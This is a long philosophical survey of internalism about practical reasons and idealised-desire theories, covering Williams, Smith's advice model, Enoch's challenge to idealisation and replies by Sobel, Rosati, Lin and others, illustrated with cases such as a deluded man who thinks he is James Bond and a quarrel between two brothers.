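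The remedy isn't always available, since there is no fully rational chameleon to advise the actual one. Even for human beings, it works for wanting but not for every attitude. A+ can want the squash player to leave the court, but he can't decide on her behalf to leave it. Nicholas Southwood holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if we would agree to live by a code forbidding it, were we perfectly rational in deliberating together. Suikkanen reports that Southwood considered rescuing this theory with the advice model but saw that he couldn't, because our improved selves can agree on how they are to live but not on how we are to live.

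### The man who thinks he is James Bond

In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) had already rejected the advice model because of much the same gap. If A+ wants A to leave the court, it doesn't follow that anyone has a desire to leave it, since A+ isn't there and A wants to hit somebody. Johnson argued that the advice model connects reasons to advice, when an internalist is supposed to connect them to motivation. He thought that, to the extent that Smith does connect them to motivation, Smith's model turns back into the example model, which Johnson preferred to keep.

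In 1999 Johnson gave a more vivid case, which Sušnik discusses. A wakes up convinced that he is James Bond. His improved self, who has no such delusion, would want him to see a doctor, so on the advice model A has a reason to see one, which seems right. But A can't go for that reason. As long as he thinks he is Bond, he sees nothing wrong with himself, and if he were free of delusions, he would have nothing to consult a doctor about. He may still go to the hospital, perhaps because he thinks an enemy agent is hiding there, but that is unrelated to why he needs a doctor.

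A defender of improved selves therefore faces a dilemma. On the example model, A's reasons could move at least his improved self, but a deluded man like Bond has no reason to see a doctor. On the advice model, Bond does have a reason to see one, but neither he nor his improved self could ever act on it. Williams made the same complaint about external reasons, so Owen Wingrave's family might well ask why Owen can't have a reason that will never move him if Bond can.

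### Fragile reasons

Sobel has an answer for the Wingraves, but it requires him to give up Williams's starting point, that a reason must be able to explain an action. He thinks this requirement was a mistake. On his view, something is a reason for a person because of its connection with that person's own concerns, whether or not the person could ever reach it by deliberating from them. Bond presumably still wants to be healthy and to keep his friends, and seeing a doctor would serve those desires, whereas joining the army would serve nothing that Owen wants. Sobel calls this position subjectivism, and accepts that some of the reasons it allows are external by Williams's definition.

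Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if a person, A, has it and A's improved self, A+, lacks it. Because turning anyone into A+ requires drastic changes, he expects fragile reasons to be common. A "superfragile" reason is one that a person can't have and be moved by at the same time. His tentative example is a food with a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once and never want to try again. A hasn't tried it and has a reason to. A+ knows the taste and recommends it to A, but doesn't want any himself.

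Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, thinks such cases don't threaten Williams's account. Someone who doesn't know much about a subject may have a reason to go to the library. A fully informed version of him would have nothing to look up, so the reason is fragile. But he can easily act on it, because he only has to notice his ignorance. Williams requires him to deliberate with the facts that bear on going to the library, which needn't include everything in the books. Similarly, A has a reason to try the food because it has an extraordinary taste he has never experienced, and somebody could tell him so.

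Robertson also finds a logical gap in Sobel's argument. Let P be "this fact gives A a reason to act" and Q be "A deliberates soundly and acts because of this fact", and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". The two claims are then:

Williams: P → ◇Q

Superfragile reasons: ¬◇(P & Q)

It is possible for a fact to give A a reason in one situation and move him in another, even if it could never do both together. Similarly, on some views, a table could have been made from either of two slightly different lots of wood, though not from both at once.

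The logic is correct, but it may not help Williams much. If A deliberates soundly from his own motives and a fact moves him to act, we would normally say that the fact is a reason for him. So it is hard to imagine Q being true without P being true.

Robertson supplies a better counterexample than Sobel's. Emma has a brain condition that makes her incapable of sound deliberation. A pill would cure her, but it would cause eternal agony to anyone who can deliberate soundly about even one thing. Emma seems to have a reason to take it. But a version of her who could deliberate soundly, even if only about the pill, wouldn't be motivated to take it. Robertson leaves open whether Williams has an answer. The advice model can account for this reason, since an improved Emma would want the actual Emma to take the pill at once.

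The example is far-fetched, but something like it happens to diabetics. A man whose blood sugar drops far enough may be too confused to work out that he needs sugar. By the time he can think clearly, he may not need it any more. His friends will still think he had a reason to eat the biscuits they were holding out. A sensible diabetic tells his friends beforehand to insist that he eat, which is much like the advice A+ is supposed to give.

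### When the adviser speaks

One might try to restore the link with motivation by letting A hear the advice. Kate Manne does something like this in "Internalism About Reasons: Sad But True?" (2014). On her view, A has a reason to do something only if A would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with him. This adviser is another flesh-and-blood human being rather than an improved A, and is wise, well informed, friendly, and good at getting through to A in particular.

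Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects with the case of Mrs Prideful, who can't stand the thought that anyone might be more rational than she is. If she ever talked to somebody who clearly was, she would become so depressed that she would stop caring about anything. Nobody is far more rational than Mrs Prideful, so she leads an ordinary life. Today she is hungry and has a reason to eat a snack. But if Manne's adviser came to reason with her about it, she would no longer care about eating one.

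Hyun's Ms Introvert is lonely and has a reason to ring an old friend who is in town. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking with the adviser, she would not want to ring the friend at all.

Manne had anticipated this kind of difficulty. A man with petrol in his glass has a reason to find out what is in it, but he will have no wish to investigate once an adviser has told him. Manne proposes a shorter conversation, in which the adviser says only that the drink isn't what he thinks it is and asks whether he would like to know more. He says yes, and is then motivated to find out. Hyun accepts this reply but thinks it doesn't work for Mrs Prideful, who collapses as soon as the conversation starts, or for Ms Introvert, who has had enough company after a minute.

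These cases don't count against Smith, because on his model nobody has to meet the adviser. Mrs Prideful's improved self can want her to have a snack without telling her, and she can have one simply because she is hungry. But the cases show why it is risky to tie reasons to motivation through an imagined event. The event may change the motives it was supposed to reveal, and then we have committed the conditional fallacy again.

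Hyun thinks Manne went wrong by explaining reasons in terms of reasoning with people. We could equally say that to reason with someone is to help her recognise reasons she already has. He adds that we can still believe a callous husband has every reason to treat his wife more kindly, which Manne had denied with regret. This doesn't follow from his counterexamples, because Williams reached Manne's conclusion about his own example of a cruel husband without imagining any conversation.

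### Tubert's repair

Tubert keeps the adviser and tries to tie the advice more closely to what A already wants. She therefore has to settle which parts of A's psychology A+ must accept as part of A's circumstances. A+ should take account of A's craving for pickles, since the craving gives A a reason to eat some, but shouldn't defer to A's desire to drink from a glass of petrol.

Her answer relies on a distinction that Thomas Nagel drew between motivated and unmotivated desires. Suppose A wants to catch the number 5 bus because he wants to go to the beach and thinks the bus goes there. His desire to catch the bus is motivated, and if the bus goes somewhere else it has no point. But he may want to go to the beach for no further reason, having simply woken up wanting to. That desire is unmotivated. Tubert thinks that A+ can correct the desire about the bus but has to take the desire for the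 beach as given. Similarly, A+ can correct the desire to drink from this glass because it depends on a desire for gin. Her version of the advice model is as follows:

A person A has a reason to φ in circumstances C if and only if A+, A's improved self, would advise A to φ in C. These circumstances include A's unmotivated desires and what A is capable of doing.

A+, A's improved self, only has to deliberate soundly about the question at hand. He needn't be fully rational or know everything, which makes it easier to regard him as the same person as A.

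This lets Tubert reply to Johnson that the advice model no longer leaves out motivation, because A+ has to base the advice on motives that A actually has. A's wish to get to the beach could move him to catch the number 5, even if he never finds out where it goes. She replies to Sobel that a consideration is a reason for A only if A acts because of it in some possible situation where C is held constant. She doubts that any superfragile reasons exist, since a friend A trusts could persuade him that the peculiar food is worth trying.

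Although A's own motives and abilities tightly constrain the advice, Tubert argues that the adviser is still needed because A's abilities may be what stops him from deliberating soundly. We can ask what a sound deliberator would want for someone who deliberates unsoundly, but not what a sound deliberator would do while deliberating unsoundly.

Tubert accepts that A has no reasons he is incapable of recognising. On her view, A's improved self, A+, won't advise him to act on considerations that could never move him, just as nobody advises a friend to save time by flying to work with her own wings. Smith (2004) reads Williams as including a similar condition, that a person must be able to grasp what his improved desires favour, and thinks this explains why cats have no reasons. Smith and Pettit later proposed that when someone can't grasp what his improved desires favour, the advice model still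 yields a reason, but an external one. Tubert rejects this proposal. Her account implies that Bond has no reason to see a doctor if he can't recognise that anything is wrong with him.

But Bond's position differs from the squash player's. If she tries to shake hands, she will hit someone, so anyone who wishes her well will want her to leave. Bond, however, is able to walk into a hospital. If his improved self knew that he would go there to catch an enemy agent and that a doctor would then examine him, that self would surely want him to go. Telling Bond that he is ill would be useless, but Smith's formula concerns what A+ wants A to do, whether or not A would listen.

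Tubert takes the idea of advice more literally. Eric Wiland describes a therapist who tells a couple to abstain from sex because he wants them to have more of it. Tubert thinks the therapist is manipulating them, and that real advice is addressed to the rational part of a person. This is a fair account of advice, but it means her adviser has nothing to offer someone whose rational part isn't working, even when it is clear what would help him.

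Taking unmotivated desires as given also has a drawback. A man may want to live on a boat, for no further reason, and lose the desire as soon as he properly imagines the damp. Williams would allow for this, but Tubert's adviser apparently has to accept the desire and weigh it against other things the man wants, such as staying dry.

### Sušnik's return to the deliberative route

Sušnik would rather do without the improved self and go back to Williams's sound deliberative route, as he did with the logic course.

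His verdict on the squash player is the opposite of Smith's. If a sound route leads from her S to shaking hands, then she has a reason to shake hands, and she has to overcome the rage that gets in the way of acting on it. She can still deliberate but is failing to do so.

This is right about the handshake, but she is unlikely to get rid of her rage in the next ten seconds, and meanwhile she has to decide where to walk. Sušnik could have accepted Smith's advice as well. If the player doesn't want to injure anybody and knows what her temper is like, she can reason soundly from her S, in a few steps, to the conclusion that she should go to the changing room. She can have a reason to shake hands and, for the moment, a much stronger one to leave.

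According to Sušnik, whether Bond has a reason to see a doctor depends on whether he could come to doubt that he is Bond. He may still have many true beliefs from his old life, and if someone tells him that he isn't Bond, he may notice that those beliefs don't fit with being a secret agent. There may then be a route to the doctor, and he may have a reason to go. But Sušnik concludes that if Bond cannot discover that anything is wrong, there is no route and he has no reason to go.

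Sušnik and Tubert both keep the connection between reasons and motivation by denying that a sufficiently deluded man has a reason to get help. His family have reasons to call a doctor, just as the cruel husband's wife has reasons to leave. But the cruel husband cares about nothing that would lead him to change, while Bond may care a great deal about his health and family and merely be mistaken, like the man with the petrol.

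Sušnik might reply that the man with the petrol would put it down if someone told him what it was, whereas Bond wouldn't believe what he was told. Lacking evidence is different from being unable to respond to it, but it isn't obvious why this difference should affect what Bond has reason to do.

Williams's formula also allows a more generous reading. As Sušnik notes, it requires only that a sound route exist, and leaves open whether A could take it from where he is now. It is true that Bond wants to be well, that he is ill and that a doctor could treat him, and these premises favour seeing a doctor. On this reading he has a reason to go, and Emma has a reason to take her pill. But then reasons are tied to motivation only in that a good argument starts from something the person wants, even if he can't follow it. This makes Williams's view hard to distinguish from Sobel's. Anyone who wants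 a closer tie has to say how capable of following the argument a person must be. If Bond's delusion comes and goes, he might have a reason to see a doctor at some times of day and not at others.

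## Why should corrected desires have authority over actual ones?

Even on the strictest reading, Williams agrees with Sobel, Smith and Railton that what a person has reason to do, or what is good for her, can depend on desires she doesn't have and may never have. Suppose a man dreams of becoming a restaurant critic, but would lose interest if he knew what the job was like. He wants the job, and the better-informed man who doesn't want it is imaginary. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why the imaginary man's desires should count for more than the real man's.

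Enoch was writing about response-dependent theories, on which something is good for a person, or gives her a reason, *because* of how she responds to it. Subjectivism about welfare, for example, holds that things are good for a person because she has some favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards them. Subjectivism about reasons holds that things favour an action because of such attitudes. Enoch meant his challenge to cover both, and morality as well.

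### The watch with the flat battery

Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check her watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what her watch reads, and a watch in good order is a better guide to it. But suppose the reading on her watch *made* it that time, so that if the hands stopped at four, it would be four. "Whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", Enoch writes. She would then have no reason to change the battery, or at least not the usual reason.

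He thinks that subjectivists are in the second situation. As Sobel presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The natural reason for improving the conditions of a response is that it will then track some independent fact more reliably.
2. According to subjectivists, a person's desires don't track facts about her good or her reasons. They make those facts true.
3. So subjectivists can't correct her desires for the natural reason.
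4. They have no other good reason that fits with subjectivism.
5. So their correction is ad hoc.

Enoch spends most of his argument on the fourth step, where he examines the other reasons he has found in the literature. The most obvious is that corrected desires give better answers. He grants for the sake of argument that they always give the right answer, but he doesn't think this is enough. With some ingenuity, one could construct many theories that did the same, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

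David Lewis had suggested a different defence, based on what people already do. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desires we end up with. Enoch accepts that we do this, but he thinks most people assume, rightly or wrongly, that some things are worth wanting whether or not we want them, and that they use their imagination to find out which. If so, they are treating their desires like the ordinary watch.

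Enoch makes one exception, for subjectivists who agree that people ordinarily assume there are independent values, argue that this assumption is mistaken, and offer corrected desires as the best available replacement. He concedes that these revisionists are in a stronger position. This is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, according to Sobel.

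Enoch also argues that the ideas that make subjectivism attractive support relying on actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and Williams wanted her reasons to be able to explain what she does. Enoch takes both ideas to be about the person as she is. He suspects that if actual desires gave plausible answers, no subjectivist would bother to correct them. Subjectivists therefore have to choose between actual desires, which fit their rationale but give the wrong answers, and corrected desires, which give better answers but lack that rationale.

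### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel's reply is about welfare, though he thinks it extends to reasons. He agrees that correction helps people see an independent fact more clearly, but he thinks that fact is what an option would be like, not whether it is good.

He illustrates this with a test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They could also run the test double-blind so that nobody could steer the result. These precautions only ensure that she is responding to how each flavour tastes. They don't assume that there is a flavour she ought to like.

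Sobel thinks informed desires deserve authority because a desire that would survive an accurate picture of its object is more truly a desire for that object. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart imagines a happy marriage, but the marriage she would get is a different one. Sobel admits that, in the ordinary sense, she does want to marry him. But her desire isn't for the marriage as it would really be, and afterwards she might well say that it wasn't what she had really wanted. Sobel regards being truly for its object as a merit in any desire, whatever the object is, so a subjectivist can favour informed desires without first deciding what is good.

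He also doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the answers they already believed in. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. If they are right, full information would be a very poor choice for anyone trying to rig the result.

Sobel answers the claim that subjectivists should start from actual desires by pointing out that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. A visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't normally regard the desire she forms after hearing the answer as foreign to her. But people can feel thoroughly alienated from desires they actually have, as a smoker may from her craving. Counting every actual desire equally is therefore an odd way to connect a person with her own good.

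Some philosophers have looked for a middle way that counts only some actual desires. Donald Hubin counts only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives more weight to desires that a person identifies with. Enoch replied that these philosophers also need to explain why some desires count and others don't. Sobel takes this reply to show how extreme Enoch's starting point is, since subjectivists would have to count even a desire to catch the wrong bus.

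Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's defence. In his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he returns to the fact that philosophers who base values on our responses rarely let all our actual responses count.

Sobel's reply seems to leave something unexplained. Accuracy is a merit in a belief because beliefs are supposed to be true, but desires aren't, so it is less clear why accuracy is a merit in a desire. Suppose a man who likes kissing his wife takes a course in microbiology, acquires a vivid and accurate understanding of what lives in the human mouth, and no longer likes kissing. His new attitude is better informed, but it is hard to believe that he had never really wanted to kiss her, or that kissing had never been good for him.

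Sobel can answer that his proposal is about what it would be like for a person to live with each option, and that the bacteria make no difference to what a kiss is *like*. This deals with the case, but it makes the proposal harder to extend from welfare to reasons. Someone may want her grandchildren to inherit a healthy forest long after she is dead. She won't experience this, so an accurate understanding of the option has to consist of facts about forests and grandchildren. We then need another way to tell which facts should be allowed to change her mind.

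Sobel mentions another possible rationale, closer to Hume. If the job of reason is to discover what is true, then a person who forms her desires in the light of all the facts has let reason influence them as far as it can. Hallvard Lillehammer objected that one argument of this kind relies on a prior idea of rationality, when many subjectivists hoped to explain such ideas in terms of desires. Sobel sets the rationale aside because it doesn't match what subjectivists have proposed. Lewis, for instance, required perfect powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

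### Lemons under a red lamp

Some defenders of correction compare reasons with colours. Norlin (1995) describes one account of colour, the one that had trouble with the shy chameleon, as a model for theories of a person's good. On that account, our eyes needn't track any further fact about a thing's colour. Yet when a lemon looks orange under a red lamp, we don't conclude that it has turned orange. If colours can depend on our responses while only responses in decent light count, the first step of Enoch's argument doesn't cover every case.

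Those who apply the comparison to reasons also question Enoch's description of ordinary thought. When people argue about what someone has reason to do, they assume that they can be wrong, but they needn't assume that reasons are independent of everyone's responses. A theory that corrects desires allows for mistakes just as well, as the example of the man with the petrol shows. So the way people argue about reasons doesn't favour independent values over corrected desires.

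The comparison with colour shows that a response-dependent theory can include a correction without contradicting itself, but it is less helpful in explaining why anyone should defer to the result. We judge colours by daylight largely because a common standard is convenient and daylight lets us tell more things apart. Nobody has to give up anything she cares about to do so. If the would-be restaurant critic asks why he should give up his ambition, he will want a better answer than that people have settled on a convention.

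Dorsey tries to find a better answer within subjectivism. He argues that, in debates about theories of a person's good and similar theories of practical reason, both sides have overlooked how different the roles of correction can be. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism requires us to correct people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Correcting a person's desires might serve to clarify what she already values or to take account of facts she doesn't know. Suppose a woman believes that her research matters more than anything else in her life, but on a Sunday evening wants only for the weekend to go on. To decide which attitude represents what she values, we might have to imagine her calmer or more consistent. We could also ask what she would want if she knew more about her career. A subjectivist can hardly avoid the first question, because the theory is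 about what she values. He needs a further argument to show that he must also supply her with new information.

### Doing without correction

Eden Lin thinks subjectivists about welfare needn't correct people's attitudes at all. *Philosopher Spotlight* (Lin 2021), his summary of his work, describes a 2019 paper in which he argued that the attitudes that matter for welfare need not be those of a fully informed or fully rational person.

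In the examples that seemed to demand correction, we can instead ask which attitudes the person has *in the life where she gets the thing*. Sobel has no desire for pineapple now, but he would love it if he ate some, so in the life where he eats it he has a favourable attitude to the taste. In the life where the woman marries her sweetheart, she soon regrets it. We get the right answers in both cases without imagining that either person is better informed than they would be in that life anyway.

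Bykvist draws a similar lesson in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while she leads it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. Murphy (1999) had already defended a view that doesn't correct desires in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. He rejected both of the usual reasons for requiring full information: that desires resting on false beliefs shouldn't count, and that desires a person lacks only through ignorance should.

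Oppressed people often adapt their desires to what they can get. A girl whose family would never let her go to school may stop wanting to go. Many philosophers have taken this as a reason to correct such desires, for example by asking what she would want if she were autonomous. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the phenomenon instead counts against correction. He thinks a subjectivist who relies on actual attitudes can explain why the girl's welfare isn't limited to the few things she has let herself want. One could point out, for instance, that she might well be very glad to be at school if she went.

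Lin's argument is about what subjectivists are free to say, and he doesn't accept subjectivism himself. He thinks nearly all subjectivist theories have implausible implications about the welfare of newborn babies, and he is inclined to believe that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes.

Subjectivists are less free to look only at attitudes within each life when the subject is reasons. In the earlier example of the woman who would love counting blades of grass if she had radical brain surgery, a subjectivist who does this may have to say that her life after the operation would go well for her. Some people will accept that, but it still seems absurd that she should have a reason to book the operation now. We can assess a person's welfare by comparing whole lives from the inside, but someone deciding what to do isn't yet living either of the lives she is choosing between.

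Lin treats reasons separately from welfare, and investigates the view that people's future desires, as well as their present ones, give them reasons now. This view faces a problem, because a person's future desires can depend on what she does now. Lin proposes a solution and extends it to a similar problem for some theories that correct desires. He also argues that a subjectivist about reasons can't claim that everyone always has a reason to do what is good for her, even if her good consists in getting what she wants. So a subjectivist could accept Lin's view of welfare and still have to correct people's desires to explain what reasons they have.

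### Knowing every life from the inside

Many subjectivist accounts require full information, and it is doubtful whether anyone could have it. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach to welfare is unworkable, fifteen years before he answered Enoch.

Suppose a young woman could become a nun, a war reporter or a farmer. Her improved self has to know what each life would be like for her. If some things can be known only from experience, reading about these lives won't be enough, and her improved self must somehow experience them all.

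The improved self could not learn what every life is like by living them one after another and remembering each, because some experiences depend on not having had others. In Sobel's example, after a few hundred first kisses she could no longer find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never been kissed. Similarly, the farmer may be contented partly because she has never lived anywhere else, and nobody who remembers being a war reporter can feel quite that contentment.

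Perhaps the improved self should forget each life before starting the next, so that every first kiss is new to her, but she also has to compare the lives. The nun may judge the religious life best while the reporter prefers reporting, and we would need a way to decide between them. If we restore all her memories at the end, the judge will be someone who has been all three women and is no longer much like any of them. Sobel concluded that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted by Murphy).

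Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion. Norlin, who reviewed her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity. Unlike choosing a flavour of ice cream, which leaves one's tastes as they were, this choice will strengthen some of a person's sensibilities and suppress others. To appreciate both lives fully, the improved self would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a being is very puzzling, not that it is impossible.

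Several writers have tried to defend the improved self, and the online writer Gwern surveys their replies in *Against utilitarianism*. Anton Tupa denies that one must take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it, since knowing enough facts about the life may be enough. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a roughly accurate ranking, as people do with ice cream. Gerald Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let someone appreciate very different points of view.

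Gwern argues that Sobel requires an improved self who never makes mistakes, and that an argument relying on this standard proves too much, because no moral theory could meet it. But on Railton's theory the improved self's wishes determine what a person's good is, so if she has the wrong idea of life on a farm, nothing else in the theory can make up for it. Gwern's reply would be a good one if she were only an expert on that good. Sobel also later defended correction on the ground that it promises an accurate forecast, and he says that a correction loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide one.

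A commenter on Gwern's essay has a better suggestion. If some well-informed versions of a person recommended one life and others recommended another, we could say that neither life is better for her. Many useful concepts have unclear cases, and we keep using the word "bald" even though we can't decide whether some people are bald. Another commenter imagines Alice, who spends a day with a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We don't need a perfect forecast to see that Alice has the better day.

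With this change, the theory can survive Sobel's argument, though it will settle fewer questions. It will give clear answers about the baboons. But the informed versions of a person seem most likely to disagree about whether to enter a convent or have children, which are the decisions she might most want advice about.

We could avoid the problem by giving up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her, as Bykvist thinks we should. If all that matters is how she feels about each life while living it, no one has to understand both lives at once. We would still have to decide whether the nun is more contented with her life than the reporter is with hers, which may also be difficult.

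### Why listen to her?

Rosati's other objection applies even if a fully informed self is possible. She thinks that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and she doubts that the wishes of the person's "Ideal Advisor" always do.

According to Norlin, acquiring full information can change a person's character. In one example, a woman freely tells her friends what is wrong with them. Her adviser, the fully informed version of her, has to understand how this makes them feel, and fully understanding it requires empathy. So the adviser may want her to be gentler. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care about this wish. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, and who needn't order the chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would like her to.

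Railton would answer that A+ wants what is best for A as she is, and so wouldn't order her a pie she hates. That deals with differences in taste. But A+ also has to decide how much A's friendships matter compared with her frankness, and he weighs them as someone with empathy. He may know everything about her and still care about different things. Murphy compares this worry with the one Ronald Dworkin and others raised about whether the decisions of Rawls's imaginary people can bind real ones.

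Sobel (1994) suggests that an improved self might find the actual person so pathetic that it wished her dead. Gwern considers this argument weak because it treats an ideal as if it were a human being with human reactions. But Railton's adviser is supposed to be an improved version of a human being, and his wishes have authority because he cares about the actual person. Information alone doesn't guarantee that this concern will survive everything he learns, so if it has to survive, the theory must include that as a condition.

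Beaulieu defends the fully informed self in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati had objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that we can count those ideals among her motives. He also argues that the changes a person would undergo in becoming fully informed are beneficial.

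The reply about ideals seems right. Someone who wishes she were more considerate already has a motive for listening to a more considerate version of herself. The claim about benefits is harder to use. If the changes are beneficial by the fully informed self's standards, we need a reason to accept those standards, and Rosati questioned whether we have one. If they are beneficial by some standard that doesn't depend on anyone's desires, Enoch will say that the theory relied on independent values all along. The remaining possibility is that the actual person would regard them as improvements.

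Under Rosati's two-tier internalism, a correction has authority for a person only if she would accept the conditions it imposes when she is in an ordinary good state of mind. Norlin mentions Rosati's phrase for this state, "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the information available. Sobel wouldn't adopt the proposal, but he thinks it does more to prevent a person's good from being alien to her than counting all her actual desires would.

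It also gives Enoch part of an answer, since the correction now gets its authority from the actual person, or at least from her under favourable conditions. The woman who would rather not know whether she has inherited a fatal disease could reasonably refuse to be guided by a version of herself who does know. A calm person who distrusts all doctors is a more awkward case, because she would refuse to be guided by any version of herself that believed them. Rosati could accept the refusal, but then this person's mistrust would prevent its own correction. Or she could require the person to lose her mistrust before deciding, but then someone can ask what gives that correction its authority.

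### How much of this applies to Williams

Williams does not require full information, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections mostly do not apply to him. Norlin observes that Rosati might accept a theory that required a person to know only what she is capable of knowing. Murphy likewise thinks that a more modest condition might escape these criticisms. The man with the petrol only has to learn what is in the bottle. He can do that without taking on a different personality, and he would hardly regard his informed self as a stranger.

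Enoch's challenge applies to Williams, whom he names. Enoch thinks that if reasons must explain what people do, the motives that matter should be the ones people actually have. Sobel replies that Williams required only that a reason be *capable* of explaining an action. Williams wanted to allow for people who fail to act on their reasons, which would be impossible if every reason had to move them. Williams can also justify correcting factual errors without appealing to any independent value, because people who deliberate already want to get the facts right.

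Besides, we hardly need a theory that corrects desires to explain the petrol case. Hubin could reach Williams's verdict from the man's actual intrinsic desires, since reading the label changes only his belief about how to satisfy them.

Williams's account is more open to objection where he allows imagination to create new desires and remove old ones. A woman deciding whether to have a child has to compare only two lives rather than thousands. But if being a parent would change what she cares about, she may be unable to imagine parenthood properly until she is a parent, and by then she may no longer be able to judge the childless life as she does now. Williams left the limits of deliberation vague, so he can say it may be indeterminate whether a sound deliberative route leads from her present motives to having the child.

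## Can better reasoning be separated from better values?

Williams lets imagination change what a person wants, but he refuses to add prudence or morality from outside. This makes sense only if we can improve someone's reasoning without deciding what she should end up wanting, and it isn't obvious that we can. For example, when a father tells his daughter to think properly about a choice, he often means that she should keep thinking until she agrees with him.

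Sobel has a test for telling better reasoning from better values. A correction is procedural only if it does not directly rule out any option as something the corrected person could value. Giving a man all the facts passes the test, because knowing them does not by itself exclude wanting to climb mountains or to humiliate his colleagues. Making him kind fails, because nobody can be kind and want to humiliate people for fun.

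Knowing the facts puts most people off drinking petrol, but only because of what petrol does and what most people want. If a man knew what it does and still wanted to drink it, correcting his factual beliefs would not change his desire.

An earlier paper, *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999), sets a stricter condition. It counts a view as Humean only if someone who followed the view's procedure could, at least in principle, end up wanting anything. A procedure that mentions no particular goal but leads everybody to the same goals would fail this condition, though it could still count as procedural under the later test. Kantians hope to find such a procedure.

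### Reaching an action and endorsing it

To decide whether Anna has a reason to learn Italian, we could ask whether she could reason without mistakes from what she cares about to the conclusion that she should learn it. Or we could ask whether some ideal figure, such as a practically wise person or a perfectly informed Anna, would endorse her learning it.

To find out what Anna can reach by reasoning, we start from her own motivational set (S), which might include affection for a grandmother in Bari. If we ask what an ideal figure would endorse, we start instead from that figure's outlook. Even if the figure is a perfectly informed Anna who began with the same affections, she judges by what she wants after the improvements.

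We may add facts, valid steps and fuller imagination to Anna's reasoning, but a new desire counts only if it grows out of what she already has. A theorist can give an ideal figure any trait they think it should have, including patience and a love of languages.

Anna also has to be able to follow the reasoning herself, because Williams wrote of a conclusion that the person "could reach". An ideal figure might endorse the Italian lessons for reasons that Anna would never understand.

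This contrast doesn't match the one between procedural and substantive corrections. Full information passes Sobel's test, but a fully informed Anna is still an ideal figure. A correction can therefore be neutral about what is worth wanting without giving Anna a path she could follow.

### The quarrelling brothers

Martin has a quick temper. His cousin tells him that Martin's brother Peter has been telling people that Martin stole money from their mother. Peter never said it, but Martin believes the cousin and wants to cut Peter out of his will and never speak to him again. Underneath, Martin is very loyal to his family.

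On a theory that doesn't correct desires at all, Martin has a reason to disown Peter, because he wants to. His loyalty gives him a reason not to, but the theory provides no way to discount his anger on the grounds that Peter is innocent.

On Williams's account, Martin's wish to disown Peter gives him no reason to do so, because he has the wish only because of a false belief. He does have a reason to make peace, since he could reach that conclusion by sound reasoning from his loyalty and the fact that Peter said nothing.

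Martin's improved self also knows that Peter is innocent, and he wants the actual Martin to make peace. But he knows about Martin's temper too. If Martin visits Peter tonight and Peter is cold to him, they will have another row, so the improved self may want Martin to write a letter first. Martin could work this out himself if he knows what he is like.

A practically wise person wouldn't have believed the cousin without asking Peter. She sees that a man who has wrongly accused his brother should apologise, and she would think so however loyal Martin felt.

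All three accounts that correct Martin's desires agree that he shouldn't disown Peter over this. Now suppose that Martin is still furious about the theft story but has never cared about Peter, and that nothing else in his S, such as a sense of fairness or a wish to please his mother, would lead him by sound reasoning to make peace.

Without correction, he still has a reason to disown Peter, and his loyalty no longer gives him a reason against it.

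On Williams's account, the anger still gives him no reason to disown Peter, because it depends on a false belief. But he no longer has a reason to make peace. He might even have a small reason to drop Peter if he would enjoy having one fewer Christmas present to buy.

Martin's improved self is hard to predict. He won't care whether the brothers make peace if full information leaves him as cold as Martin is, but he will care if nobody could vividly understand Peter's hurt without caring about it. A theorist who appeals to the improved self has to say which is true, and that isn't easy to find out.

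The practically wise person doesn't change her mind. She never relied on Martin's loyalty, and she regards its absence as another of his faults.

Learning the truth about Peter removes the same reason in both versions, on every account that corrects desires. The accounts differ over the missing loyalty. Anyone can show Martin that he is wrong about what Peter said, but it is much less clear what mistake he makes in not caring about his brother.

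### What kind of correction is it to remove a false belief?

O'Neill uses "abstraction" for leaving truths out and "idealisation" for adding falsehoods. Correcting Martin's belief about Peter may look like abstraction, because we set that belief aside. It may also look like idealisation, because we consider a Martin who knows more than the real one.

It is neither. The argument runs like this:

1. Martin wants to disown Peter only because he believes that Peter called him a thief.
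2. Peter didn't.
3. A desire that someone has only because of a false belief gives him no reason to act on it.
4. So Martin's desire gives him no reason to disown Peter.

The premises about Martin and Peter are true of them as they are. The argument mentions Martin's false belief and never implies that he knows the truth.

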